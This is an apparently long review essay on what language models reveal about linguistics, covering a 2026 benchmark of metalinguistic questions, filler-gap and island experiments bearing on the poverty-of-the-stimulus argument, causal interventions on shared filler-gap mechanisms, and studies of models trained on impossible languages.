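*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, October 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence. Eleven specialists in linguistics, philosophy and literature wrote 236 open-ended questions with ideal answers. In one, somebody says there is a lot of backstory, and a friend replies "Drop the lore man". The friend may want to hear the story or to skip it, and a full answer has to give both readings. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave only one reading, and they chose different ones.

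Human assessors scored 17 models. The table shows the top three and the two families that included a base model. Scores are percentages of the maximum on the 222 questions used for the main comparisons.

| Model | Training after text prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | yes | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | yes | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | yes | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | yes | 49.1% |
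| DeepSeek V3 | yes | 40.5% |
| Ministral 3 14B Instruct | yes | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 Base | no | 2.7% |
| Ministral 3 14B Base | no | 2.5% |

Foster and colleagues conclude from the models' uneven performance that the further training adds linguistic abilities piecemeal, without producing a general ability to analyse language. The 17 models averaged 45% on logic and 37% on literary and textual questions. The human assessors gave none of them any credit for explaining what happens to Hamlet's soliloquy when someone rewrites it in the style of a chatbot.

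The gap between base models and their successors is clearly real, but it does not show that the base models lacked the relevant knowledge. Base models are not trained to answer questions, and in this test they also received no worked examples and had a shorter output limit. The claim about piecemeal learning is less secure. The questions varied in difficulty and sometimes required knowledge of Shakespeare or Kant, and nobody gave the whole test to people. People might also score unevenly, as a phonologist would if they did well on questions about sound patterns and badly on questions about *Othello*.

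Models' explicit knowledge of less familiar languages is much patchier. Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, turned a database of 2,660 languages into multiple-choice questions, such as whether adjectives come before or after nouns. GPT-4o, already an old model, did best, with 36.7% accuracy. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would have scored higher. Accuracy was higher for languages with larger Wikipedias, which suggests that the models' knowledge depended on how much training text they had in or about a language.

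### Analysing a language and knowing one

People can know a language without being able to analyse it, and linguists can use a published grammar to analyse sentences in a language they don't speak. The two abilities are also separate in models. Base models usually assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair, yet they scored almost nothing on LALA. Training models to follow instructions makes them better at talking about grammar, but Foster and colleagues cite a study of 101 languages, by Jumelet and colleagues, in which it sometimes made them slightly worse at minimal pairs, which test grammar more directly.

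A model's explicit answers may draw heavily on what linguists have written. When Rakshit and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the seven difficult sentences, its ratings correlated at 0.60 with people's, which could easily be chance with so few sentences. The correlation rose to 0.89 when they told it to answer as a "usage-based" linguist, one who treats grammar as a skill learned through communication. When they told it to answer as an expert in generative syntax, it agreed with the generative verdict on five of the seven. The instructions changed the model's judgements but not what it had learned. *Speaking of Language* (2026) lists as an open question how far such answers come from text about language, and how well they match the generalisations a model relies on when it uses language.

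Murphy and colleagues set out to challenge Ambridge and Blything's claim that "large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics". Asking a model to analyze sentences explicitly is the right way to test that claim, but not a good way to test whether the model has learned English. In 2025, o3-mini-high made basic mistakes about which sentences are grammatical and gave bad reasons for its judgments, so it was fair to object that it was not better than theoretical linguists.

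Failures in ordinary understanding are more serious, and some remain. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models, including GPT-5, with 313 people in four languages on two kinds of sentence with "if". In the first, Mary says that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and the lawn has not been mowed. Logic leaves open whether Paul got the money, but people generally infer that he did not. In the second, Mary says "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", and people infer that there is pizza whether or not John is hungry. Some models followed the logic perfectly and missed these inferences, while others interpreted both kinds of sentence the same way. Models trained to reason did no better than the rest.

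Understanding the Mary example takes no training in linguistics, so Lupyan's example of the five-year-old does not defend the models here. But the scoring reverses that of the earlier comprehension test, which two of the same researchers had helped to design. Readers lost marks in that test for assuming that Mary got a kiss back, because the text did not strictly say so, whereas a model now loses marks for going no further than what the text strictly says. People also answered the questions in both tests, and their answers are a better standard than either scoring rule for a claim about human-likeness.

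## Question formation and what can be learned from the input

The chatbots in these tests had completed every stage of training, so the results show little about how a learner could acquire a grammar. Linguists who study acquisition want to know which parts of a grammar a learner could pick up from ordinary sentences, without a built-in preference for the right answer. Much of the work that tests this with language models uses English questions, because speakers have firm judgements about kinds of question they have hardly ever heard.

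### Fillers, gaps and islands

In "I know who you talked with yesterday", "with" has no object after it, and the listener understands "who" as its object. Linguists call "who" the filler, the empty position the gap, and the link between them a filler-gap dependency. A sentence is ungrammatical if it has a filler without a gap, as in "I know who you talked with Mary yesterday", or a gap without a filler, as in "I know that you talked with yesterday". Relative clauses contain the same kind of link ("the robot that the student made"), and so does topicalization, which puts a phrase at the front of a sentence ("This robot, the student made").

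A filler can be several clauses away from its gap, but some parts of a sentence cannot normally contain the gap. The linguist John Ross described these parts, called islands, in 1967. They include clauses beginning with "after", either of two clauses joined by "and", and usually the subject of a clause.

A gap inside an island is sometimes acceptable if the sentence has a second gap outside it. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is bad because the subject "John's talking to" contains a gap. The sentence becomes acceptable if another gap replaces "you". The gap in the subject is called parasitic because it depends on the other one. Across-the-board movement is similar in that a filler can link to a gap in one of two joined clauses only if it also links to a gap in the other.

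| Pattern | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Filler and gap | I know who you talked with (gap) yesterday. | I know who you talked with Mary yesterday. |
| Island | Who did he trust (gap) after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing (gap)? |
| Parasitic gap | I know who John's talking to (gap) is going to annoy (gap) soon. | I know who John's talking to (gap) is going to annoy you soon. |
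| Across-the-board movement | Which boy did you say that Kim hated (gap) and that Mary loved (gap) yesterday? | Which boy did you say that Kim hated (gap) and that Mary loved Ann yesterday? |

These patterns are a standard example of the poverty of the stimulus. Parents do not tell children that the sentences in the right-hand column are wrong, and a child who has never heard such a sentence might conclude only that it is rare. Yet children respect some islands from about age three, according to experiments that Yang, Bisazza and colleagues review in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026).

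### Measuring whether a model expects a gap

To test whether a model has learned the basic dependency, Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, use four versions of each sentence:

- "I remember what the nurse should administer to the patient" (filler and gap)
- "I remember what the nurse should administer the new medicine to the patient" (filler, no gap; ungrammatical)
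- "I remember that the nurse should administer to the patient" (gap, no filler; ungrammatical)
- "I remember that the nurse should administer the new medicine to the patient" (neither)

Since "administer" needs an object, the next word shows whether there is a gap. If it is "to", the object is missing, and if it is "the", the object is probably there. Suppose a model gives these words the following probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

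| Beginning of the sentence | "to" (gap) | "the" (no gap) |
|---|---|---|
| I remember what the nurse should administer … | 1/4, or 2 bits | 1/32, or 5 bits |
| I remember that the nurse should administer … | 1/64, or 6 bits | 1/4, or 2 bits |

The filler lowers the surprisal of the gap by 4 bits and raises the surprisal of the object by 3 bits. A model that has learned the dependency in both directions should show both effects. GPT-2 showed the effect on gaps in 95.8% of the test items and the effect on objects in all of them.

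The prediction is different for islands. A filler cannot link to a gap inside an island, so replacing "that" with "who" should not make such a gap any less surprising. In *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (2024), Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy applied this test to eight of the most-studied islands, and GPT-2 behaved as predicted on all eight. They also tested a recurrent network trained on Wikipedia text equal in length to roughly eight years of a child's input. They concluded that a learner could acquire these rules without innate knowledge specific to language.

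If a filler has no effect on a model's predictions inside an island, the model may have learned the island constraint, or it may have failed to retain information about the filler. Parasitic gaps can help to separate these possibilities. In "I know who the nurse admitted after she inspected yesterday", the gap after "admitted" makes the later gap acceptable, so the filler should affect predictions at the later gap. Wilcox and colleagues found that it had no effect on GPT-2's predictions, with or without the earlier gap. Either GPT-2 had learned the island without its exception, or the filler had stopped affecting its predictions by that point.

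### Failures on the exceptions

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, used these exceptions to reply to Wilcox, Futrell and Levy. They tested seven models. Two small ones had learned from about ten months' worth of transcribed speech to children, and two from Wikipedia. The other three were GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-J, whose training text would take a child between 730 and 36,500 years to hear. All seven passed on one example of a simple gap and one of an island. Lan and colleagues then generated 8,064 sets of sentences with parasitic gaps and 6,624 with across-the-board movement from templates.

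They measured how strongly a model preferred a gap at the point where the sentences diverge:

Δ = surprisal(continuation without a gap) − surprisal(continuation with a gap)

In the invented example about the nurse, Δ is 5 − 2 = 3 bits after "what" and 2 − 6 = −4 bits after "that". A model passed the direct test if Δ was positive with a filler, meaning the model preferred the grammatical continuation. It passed a more lenient test if Δ was higher with a filler than without one. A model with a Δ of −1 with a filler and −5 without would fail the direct test but pass the lenient one, because the filler raised Δ by 4 bits. The lenient test is useful because the direct one often compares "soon" with "you", a very common word that a model might favour regardless of the grammar.

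On the direct test, GPT-3 was right on 40.9% of the parasitic gaps and 71.6% of the across-the-board sentences. No other model scored above 18.1% on the parasitic gaps or 30.1% on the across-the-board sentences, so these models usually gave the ungrammatical continuation a higher probability. Nearly all the models did better on the lenient test, but Lan and colleagues thought only GPT-J and GPT-3 did convincingly well, and both had been trained on far more text than any child hears.

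Some test sentences have a second reading that may have lowered the scores. If "John's" is short for "John is", then "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" can mean, rather awkwardly, that the person John is talking to is going to annoy you. "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon" comes close to saying that the person John met will annoy you. A model might have favoured "you" because of these readings. They cannot explain all the failures, because many of the parasitic-gap sentences used phrases such as "John's failure to dance with", where "John's" cannot mean "John is". Human ratings would have shown how much the second readings matter, but Lan and colleagues considered speakers' judgements clear and did not collect ratings.

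### Adding the missing examples

A low score may mean that the training text contained too little evidence, or that the model was bad at using it. To distinguish these explanations, Lan and colleagues added 200 grammatical sentences based on the two patterns to the Wikipedia text and retrained one of the models. They gave the added sentences a different structure from the test sentences, so that the model could not pass just by repeating what it had memorised. One added sentence was "I know who John's praising of amused lately".

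| Test | Original text | With added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Across-the-board movement, direct | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Across-the-board movement, lenient | 56.7% | 97.2% |
| Parasitic gaps, direct | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gaps, lenient | 14.4% | 65.5% |

A tiny addition to a text of about 90 million tokens produced these large gains on the lenient test. The gains show that the model could use direct examples, and Lan and colleagues tentatively infer that it had failed before partly because the original text contained too few.

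The model still preferred the ungrammatical continuation for nearly 95% of the parasitic gaps, and Lan and colleagues do not claim that it had learned the construction. They also trained it only once on the enriched text, so the size of the gains is uncertain. The added sentences and the test sentences both began with "I know who John", so the model might have learned something narrow about how such sentences end. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass the lenient test by a shortcut, such as making "soon" more likely anywhere after "who". Testing the retrained model on parasitic gaps in different sentences, such as "Which letters did she burn without opening?", would show how far it had generalised.

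### Models as proxies

The same three researchers and Imry Ziv later explained more explicitly what such experiments can contribute. They use a language model as a proxy for a theory that nobody has yet spelled out. In that theory, the learner has few biases specific to language but, unlike the model, distinguishes competence from performance and grammatical sentences from likely ones. Because the model also lacks strong linguistic biases, its successes might suggest that such a learner would succeed too.

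Ziv and colleagues tested eight models. The smallest was trained on about ten months' worth of input, and the largest, a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on more than 800,000 years' worth. The new across-the-board sentences, like the one about Kim and Mary in the table of patterns, lack the second reading that complicated the earlier test. On both parasitic gaps and across-the-board movement, every model except Llama usually gave the ungrammatical continuation a higher probability. Llama's success suggests that this kind of network can approximate the patterns if it receives enough text. The amount of text is therefore a plausible part of the problem for the smaller models.

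They also tested a restriction on the word "that". English speakers accept "Who did you say loves Sue?" and "Who did you say that Sue loves?" but generally reject "Who did you say that loves Sue?" Children hear very little that bears on this. Ziv and colleagues cite a count of 11,308 utterances to children, in which 13 questions had a gap in the subject position of a clause without "that" and none had a subject gap in a clause with "that". This absence alone proves little, since only two questions had a gap in any position in a clause with "that".

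After "Who did you say that", all the models except Llama gave "loves" a higher probability than "Sue". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many names and pronouns could come after "that", so any one name will have a low probability even if the model gives a high probability to subjects as a whole. Ziv and colleagues used only direct comparisons in these tests, without the adjustment for a model's general preferences that Lan and colleagues had made in their lenient test.

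### What a failure leaves open

The argument from the poverty of the stimulus can be put in three steps:

1. Children come to know a certain pattern.
2. No learner without a bias towards that pattern could acquire it from the input children receive.
3. Therefore, children have such a bias.

If a model without the bias learned the pattern from a child's input, that would refute step 2. A model's failure to learn it does not prove step 2, because the step is a claim about every possible unbiased learner and the experiment tested only one. A better unbiased learner might learn the pattern from the same text.

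So the failures on parasitic gaps undermine Wilcox, Futrell and Levy's claim that language models disprove step 2 for English questions as a whole. They do not undermine it for simple gaps, where the models succeeded. They also do not establish that children need an innate constraint. Lan and colleagues accept this and say the models' own limitations might entirely explain the failures. But they think it more likely that the input is too poor, because the tests were lenient, some models had far more text than a child, and one model improved when given better examples.

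These are reasonable grounds for taking step 2 more seriously, but they are weaker than the large number of failed learners suggests, because all the models were neural networks trained on text by similar methods and may share a weakness. The retraining experiment shows that direct examples help, but the original text may still have contained indirect evidence that a different learner could have used, as Lan and colleagues also point out.

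Even if step 2 is true, the bias need not be specific to language, and Lan and colleagues deliberately do not address whether it is. Futrell and Mahowald write that language models count against the idea that the biases needed to learn language must be "narrowly linguistic and categorically hard", not against innate biases in general. A learner might instead begin with many mild preferences, some useful only for language and others useful for many kinds of learning. The failures on parasitic gaps are compatible with this view, since the missing preference could be mild and general.

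Even if an unbiased model learned parasitic gaps from a child's input, children might still have a learning bias. Ziv and colleagues note that a theory with strong biases could still better explain why the same patterns recur across languages. They also use models as proxies to study that question.

### Ratings from larger models

Johnsen also treats models as proxies but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He collected ratings from GPT-4 and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for 80 sets of sentences in English and Norwegian. GPT-4's ratings for parasitic gaps in English always matched the expected judgements. On across-the-board movement, it scored 83% in English but only 29% in Norwegian. Johnsen concludes that models can learn much of this grammar from text without innate knowledge of it.

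The results conflict with those of Lan and Ziv less directly than they seem to. Johnsen tested very large models trained further to follow instructions, and he asked for ratings instead of measuring probabilities. The largest model in Ziv and colleagues' study also usually preferred the grammatical continuation. Both sets of results fit the view that these networks can learn parasitic gaps, but only from far more text than a child hears. GPT-4 may also have learned about such sentences from linguistics papers or from its later training.

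The scoring is also hard to interpret. In one part of the paper, Johnsen labels "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" ungrammatical, but in another he says that such sentences should generally count as well formed. They are grammatical, because a pronoun can always replace a parasitic gap. It is therefore unclear what a perfect score on the full set would mean.

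Johnsen also tested yes/no questions. To turn "The boy who is crying will go outside" into a question, English speakers move "will", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, although "is" comes first in the sentence. GPT-4 reliably accepted "Will the boy who is crying go outside?" and rejected "Had the boy who is crying will go outside?" But moving the wrong verb could not produce the second sentence, because "had" does not occur in the original statement. A learner who adopted the rule "move the first auxiliary" would say "Is the boy who crying will go outside?", so the informative comparison is between that sentence and the correct question.

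Suzuki and Sugawara describe the evidence from proxies as mixed, and suggest that a result is more credible when models with different designs and training texts agree. By this standard, the smaller models' failures on across-the-board movement are fairly credible. The successes Johnsen reports are counterexamples to the claim that no amount of text could teach a neural network about parasitic gaps, but they do not settle what a model could learn from a child's input.

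### Training on a child's share of language

Yang and colleagues addressed this by training models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. Estimates of how many words children hear by the age of five range from 6 million to 60 million. Transcribed speech made up about three quarters of each of the three smaller collections. The tests covered yes/no questions, islands, reflexive pronouns such as "herself", and the contraction "wanna". English speakers can say "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?" to ask which person you want to laugh.

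Neural networks did better than chance after training on only 10 million words. This is evidence against the strongest nativist claim, that only a learner with innate syntax could generalise in these ways from so little input. But as the amount of text increased, the networks made less progress than children seem to. The comparison with children is rough, because developmental psychologists used different tests. Yang and colleagues also report that Chang and colleagues (2025), using a stricter method, found that models trained on 10 million to 100 million words had not acquired two kinds of island.

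Yang and colleagues then gave the models extra biases, two specific to language and one general. These improved the models' grammar overall but did not consistently help with the poverty-of-the-stimulus patterns, and different biases helped with different patterns. A nativist theory therefore has to specify a linguistic bias that produces the right generalisations, not just claim that learners need one, and the two linguistic biases in this study did not produce them reliably. The study did not test parasitic gaps or across-the-board movement, so the dispute about them remains where Lan and colleagues left it.

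### One mechanism or several

Many linguistic theories hold that questions, relative clauses and topicalization all involve the same kind of link between a filler and a gap. If a learner also treats them alike, it can use questions, which are common, to learn about constructions it rarely meets. Counting only the examples of a rare construction would then underestimate the available evidence.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, looked for a shared mechanism by changing the internal states of the open Pythia models. After "I know who the man liked", the model should expect a full stop, because the object is a gap. After "I know that the man liked", it should expect an object such as "him". The researchers searched the hidden states for a direction that carries this difference. They then replaced the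 second sentence's value along that direction with the first sentence's value, and left everything else unchanged:

new state = b + (s · a − b · a) a

Here b is the hidden state for the sentence with "that", s is the state for the sentence with "who", and a is the direction, with length 1. If b = (1, 4), s = (5, 9) and a = (1, 0), the new state is (5, 4), which differs from b only in the first number. If the model now predicts a full stop after "I know that the man liked", the direction affects whether it predicts a gap. The probes for grammaticality did not provide this sort of causal evidence.

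Boguraev and colleagues tested whether a direction found in one construction works in another. They took directions from sentences like "I know who the man liked" and applied them to sentences like "It was clear that the man liked", to see whether the model would now expect a gap as it does after "It was the boy that the man liked". The directions transferred between the seven constructions they tested much better than they did to two control tasks, one of which was subject-verb agreement. The model therefore uses at least partly the same mechanism for different filler-gap constructions.

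However, the mechanism was less general than the one in most linguistic theories. Transfer was stronger when both fillers were people or both were things, even though this doesn't affect the sentence's structure. Transfer was also weak between sentences with one clause and sentences with two, although linguists generally assume that the same dependency can cross any number of clauses. Boguraev and colleagues point out that the rules people use may be less uniform than the theories suggest, so human language may have similar irregularities.

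Rarer constructions tended to receive more from the others and common ones to contribute more, though there were exceptions. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that a model is trained on too few examples of a rare construction to develop a separate mechanism for it, so it reuses the mechanisms for common constructions that resemble it. The common constructions would then be a form of indirect evidence about the rare one, which anyone arguing from the poverty of the stimulus has to rule out. But Pythia's training text was far larger than a child's input, and the experiment did not include parasitic gaps or across-the-board movement.

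Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated the experiment with a small model trained on up to 100 million words, chosen to resemble what children hear and read. They compared questions to topicalization, which is almost absent from speech to children. Their score measures how far the intervention shifts the model's odds from one continuation to the other. If "him" is 8 times as probable as the full stop before the intervention, and the full stop is 3 times as probable as "him" afterwards, the odds have shifted by a factor of 24. The score is the logarithm of 24, which is about 3.2 if the logarithm is natural.

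| Direction found in | Tested on | Score after 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 10.56 |
| Topicalization | Topicalization | 9.79 |
| Topicalization | Questions | 7.82 |
| Questions | Topicalization | 6.21 |

The small model also developed a partly shared mechanism, though the directions worked better within a construction than across constructions. Unexpectedly, the directions transferred better from the rare construction to the common one than the other way round. Desai and Nair suggest that the model may have developed a more specialised mechanism for questions because it saw so many of them. The difference disappeared with further training.

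The score was about 3 after 10 million words and rose above 8, which Desai and Nair treat as strong, only after about 50 million. Children show signs of understanding these dependencies at about 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that models need far more input than children do, and that this suggests a need for biases specific to language.

The first conclusion is plausible, but the size of the gap depends on how one converts words into years. Desai and Nair treat 10 million words as the input of a child between two and five, whereas Ziv and colleagues treat it as a single year's input. By Ziv and colleagues' estimate, a child of 18 months has heard about 16 million words, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. It is also unclear what score the model would need to match an 18-month-old, because nobody can perform the same intervention on a child.

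The second conclusion does not follow from the experiment. Desai and Nair acknowledge that their model had only text, so it may have learned more slowly than a child because it lacked sound, sight and other people to talk to, rather than because it lacked a linguistic bias. To show that the model lacked something specific to language, researchers would have to add a linguistic bias to one model and a general bias to an otherwise identical one, and find that only the first learned filler-gap dependencies as quickly as children do.

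## Languages no human community speaks

Lan and colleagues tested language models on patterns that speakers know and found that many of the models had not learned them. Chomsky, by contrast, thinks that language models learn too much, because they can acquire languages that no child could. Linguists call an invented language impossible if they think no human language could have its rules.

### The argument from learning too much

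A standard example is a rule that counts words. Moving the third word of "The dog will bark" to the front gives the correct question, "Will the dog bark?" Moving the third word of "The dog in the corner will bark" gives "In the dog the corner will bark?", which no English speaker would say. Speakers instead move "will", which they find by knowing which words make up the subject. The subject here, "the dog in the corner", is a constituent, a group of words that behaves as a unit. As Hunter (2024) writes in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, rules that refer to constituents occur throughout the world's languages, but linguists know of no rule that works only by counting.

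Generative linguists explain this asymmetry by how children learn. Chomsky argued in 1988 that the same properties of the mind that let a child acquire one type of language make other types unlearnable. In the 2023 *New York Times* essay, he and his co-authors wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". Andrea Moro, Matteo Greco and Stefano Cappa argued that year that the distinction cannot even be formulated for a language model. If a model would learn a counting language as easily as English, it cannot explain why nobody speaks one.

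Futrell and Mahowald compare this objection to a familiar one about epicycles, the circles upon circles Ptolemy used to describe how the planets move. Enough epicycles can reproduce any path, so using them to fit the planets' real paths doesn't help explain why the planets move as they do.

If the models really are this flexible, there is a good argument against offering them as theories of the human learner. But the argument depends on learning being the reason human languages lack counting rules, and the cause could instead be the demands of conversation or the way languages change. Models can still be used to prove that something is learnable, and such a proof is most convincing when the learner has few restrictions.

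A model could also fall between total flexibility and a human-like limit. It might have a bias, learning a real language somewhat more easily than altered versions of it, without having a sharp boundary, which would require learning every real language more easily than every impossible one. The claim about people also has a stricter and a weaker version. Chomsky has written of languages "unattainable by the language faculty", but Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, describe a weaker version in which people only have strong biases against such languages.

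### English with its words rearranged

The only experiment that Chomsky and his allies cited was by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, who reported in 2020 that recurrent networks learned subject-verb agreement accurately even from partly reversed sentences. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test on a Transformer. They altered every sentence in BabyLM, a collection of English text meant to resemble the language a child encounters, in several ways. They then trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch five times on each altered version, with different random starting points. The table shows what they did to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." GPT-2's software splits the last word into "books", "he" and "lf".

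| Alteration | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | any order |
| Fixed shuffle | One order for all sentences with the same number of tokens | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Local shuffle | One order within each run of 3, 5 or 10 tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Even-odd shuffle | Every other token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
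| Partial reversal | Reverse everything after a randomly placed marker | He cleans his very messy books (marker) . lf he |
| Full reversal | Reverse the whole sentence | . lf he (marker) books messy very his cleans He |
| Token counting | Put the verb's singular or plural marker four tokens after it | He clean his very messy books (singular) he lf . |
| Word counting | Put the marker four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf (singular) . |

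The control for the shuffles was ordinary English. For the reversals, it was English with the extra marker but no reversal, and for the counting rules, it was English with the singular or plural marker directly after the verb.

Kallini and colleagues measured difficulty by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal per token. An average surprisal of 4 bits gives a perplexity of 16, the same uncertainty as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens. They tested each model on 10,000 new sentences in the language it was trained on. An easier language should give lower perplexity after fewer training steps.

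The control language had the lowest perplexity in every group. The random shuffle had the highest, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local shuffles, which had lower perplexity when the runs were shorter. The reversed languages were much closer to their control, and the differences for the counting rules were "quite minimal".

A counting rule affects only one token in a sentence, so an average over all tokens could hide a real difficulty. Kallini and colleagues therefore also measured surprisal at the markers. The control model predicted the markers best and had the highest surprisal when one was missing. The other two models also learned to predict where the markers belonged, though less well, and counting tokens was easier than counting words. One would not expect that last result from people, because they do not hear a word like "bookshelf" as three separate tokens.

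Leivada and colleagues object that the ranking of these languages is arbitrary. They argue that linguists have no settled theory of what is impossible, and that if no language has either of two structures, neither is more absent than the other. Kallini and colleagues had conceded that there is no agreed definition, but their main result does not depend on one. It requires only that each altered language be clearly impossible and that English be easier for the models to learn. The objection does count against treating the order of difficulty as a scale of how impossible the languages are for humans.

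### Why the altered languages were harder

A gap in perplexity can come from the language or from the learner. Most of the alterations are reversible, so each altered sentence comes from exactly one English sentence and is exactly as probable as its original:

P(altered sentence) = P(original sentence)

A perfect predictor would therefore have the same total surprisal on both, so if GPT-2 does worse on the altered language, the reason must be how GPT-2 learns. The random shuffle is different because nobody can undo it. Eight different words have 40,320 possible orders, so even a perfect predictor could need up to 15.3 extra bits for an eight-word sentence. The model's difficulty with random shuffles is therefore not evidence of a human-like bias.

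The fixed shuffle is reversible but very complicated. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) point out that the shuffle uses a different order for each sentence length in tokens, so the model has to learn many languages instead of one. Any learner that prefers simple patterns would struggle with it, whether or not it resembled a child.

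This explanation works less well for the local and even-odd shuffles, which apply one short rule to every sentence. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has a bias towards information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to appear close together. In "big brown box", "brown" and "box" help predict each other and are adjacent, but the even-odd shuffle would separate them. Human languages generally keep such words close, perhaps because people also process speech as it arrives.

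Locality also explains why full reversal has a small effect, since it leaves every word as far from its neighbours as before. Reversal keeps constituents together too, so reversed English is a doubtful example of an impossible language. Kallini and colleagues remark that its syntax might look plausible, but they count it as impossible because it would disrupt, for example, the link between a pronoun and an earlier noun. The shuffles are therefore good evidence that GPT-2 has a bias that suits human languages, but much weaker evidence that the bias concerns constituents, which are the subject of Chomsky's argument.

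### Counting against constituents

The counting rules were supposed to address that question, but Hunter shows the comparison was uneven. The marker comes directly after the verb in the control language and four words later in the word-counting language. The languages therefore differ both in whether the rule counts words and in whether the marker is next to the verb. GPT-2 may have done worse on the word-counting language only because of the distance.

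A bias against counting would have to appear when both rules work at a distance. Hunter proposes comparing the counting rule with one that puts the marker at the end of the phrase following the verb, which is often the object:

| English | Counting rule | Constituent rule |
|---|---|---|
| He cleans the bookshelf with glee | He clean the bookshelf with glee (S) | He clean the bookshelf (S) with glee |
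| He cleans it with a big red broom | He clean it with a big (S) red broom | He clean it (S) with a big red broom |
| He cleans the bookshelf that is messy | He clean the bookshelf that is (S) messy | He clean the bookshelf that is messy (S) |

The counting rule always puts the marker (S) four words after the verb. Under the constituent rule, the distance varies, so a learner has to know where the object ends. If GPT-2 learned the constituent rule more easily, it would show the same asymmetry that linguists see in human languages. Hunter admits that the artificial languages would be hard to build, because linguists disagree about the structure of some sentences and software would have to find the right phrase automatically.

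He adds that a model could have some success at counting and still resemble people, because people might learn a simple counting rule in an experiment by using abilities other than their language faculty. Both people and models should be judged by which of the two rules they learn more easily. The later studies of other languages did not include Hunter's comparison, so it remains open whether language models learn rules based on constituents more easily than rules based on counting.

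### Twelve languages, and then nine

Results from English might not hold for other languages. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on 12 languages from four families. They used translations of the same sentences, about 10 million words in the English version, so that no language had easier content. They also created nine altered versions of each language, using various shuffles and a full reversal.

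In 11 of the 12 languages, the real language had lower average perplexity than all of its altered versions at every checkpoint during training. The exception was Italian, where swapping every two neighbouring tokens gave slightly lower perplexity, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.353). Some gaps became small later in training, especially in French, Italian and Portuguese. Kallini and colleagues had found the bias in English, and this result extends it well beyond that language.

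Yang and colleagues then pooled the languages to look for a boundary between real and altered ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in runs of three tokens. A classifier using perplexity alone to separate real from altered languages reached an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 would be perfect. They conclude that GPT-2 has no sharp boundary between the two.

This second result is harder to interpret because perplexity depends partly on how the software divides each language into tokens. The researchers found no significant link between perplexity and the number of tokens per word, but with 11 languages they could have missed one (correlation 0.56, p = 0.076). High perplexity in Arabic does not show that Arabic is harder to learn than shuffled English. Comparisons within a language are better evidence because they avoid most of this problem.

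The study also tested word orders that linguists have never found but that may be possible. In 1963 Joseph Greenberg described which orders of determiner, number, adjective and noun occur in the world's languages, and an order like "red three these boxes" is not among them. GPT-2's perplexity did not distinguish the orders that occur from those that do not, though the model did better on the real orders in a separate test of generalisation. The evidence that GPT-2 has even a bias towards real orders is therefore mixed.

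Ziv, Lan and Chemla got a much more negative result in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*. They trained GPT-2 on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on six altered versions of each. Some of the alterations were familiar, such as full reversal and a marker three tokens after each verb. Another swapped the first and third tokens of every sentence. For each of the 54 pairs, the researchers averaged the difference between the two learning curves:

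mean difference = average of (perplexity of real language − perplexity of altered language)

A negative number means that the real language was easier. The number was negative in 28 of the 54 pairs, close to the 27 expected by chance (p = 0.892). In most languages the curves nearly coincided.

That overall count combines very different cases. Local shuffling made the language harder in eight of the nine languages, while full reversal and swapping the first and third tokens each did so in only two. The other three alterations therefore made the language harder in 16 of 27 cases. A learner with a bias towards locality should find a locally shuffled language harder to learn but a fully reversed one nearly as easy as the original, and swapping two tokens at the start of a sentence changes very little for any learner. The count also gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one.

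Ziv, Lan and Chemla also seem to have trained only one model on each dataset. Their total of about 81 hours, at about an hour per run, matches one run for each of the nine versions (six altered and three controls) in nine languages. Small differences in either direction could therefore be due to the random starting point. Kallini and colleagues trained five models per language, and Yang and colleagues trained three.

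The study is still hard to dismiss, because its global shuffle resembles alterations that were clearly harder to learn in the earlier experiments. Differences in tokenization may partly explain the conflicting results. Ziv, Lan and Chemla divided text at spaces and moved whole words, whereas the earlier shuffles could scatter pieces of a word like "bookshelf" across a sentence, which would make a language harder to learn for reasons unrelated to syntax. The training schedules also differed. Ziv, Lan and Chemla acknowledge that such choices could reverse the pattern, but argue that a good measure of learning should not depend so heavily on them. They are right, and the point applies to the positive results too, because a preference that depends on technical settings is unlikely to explain why human languages are alike.

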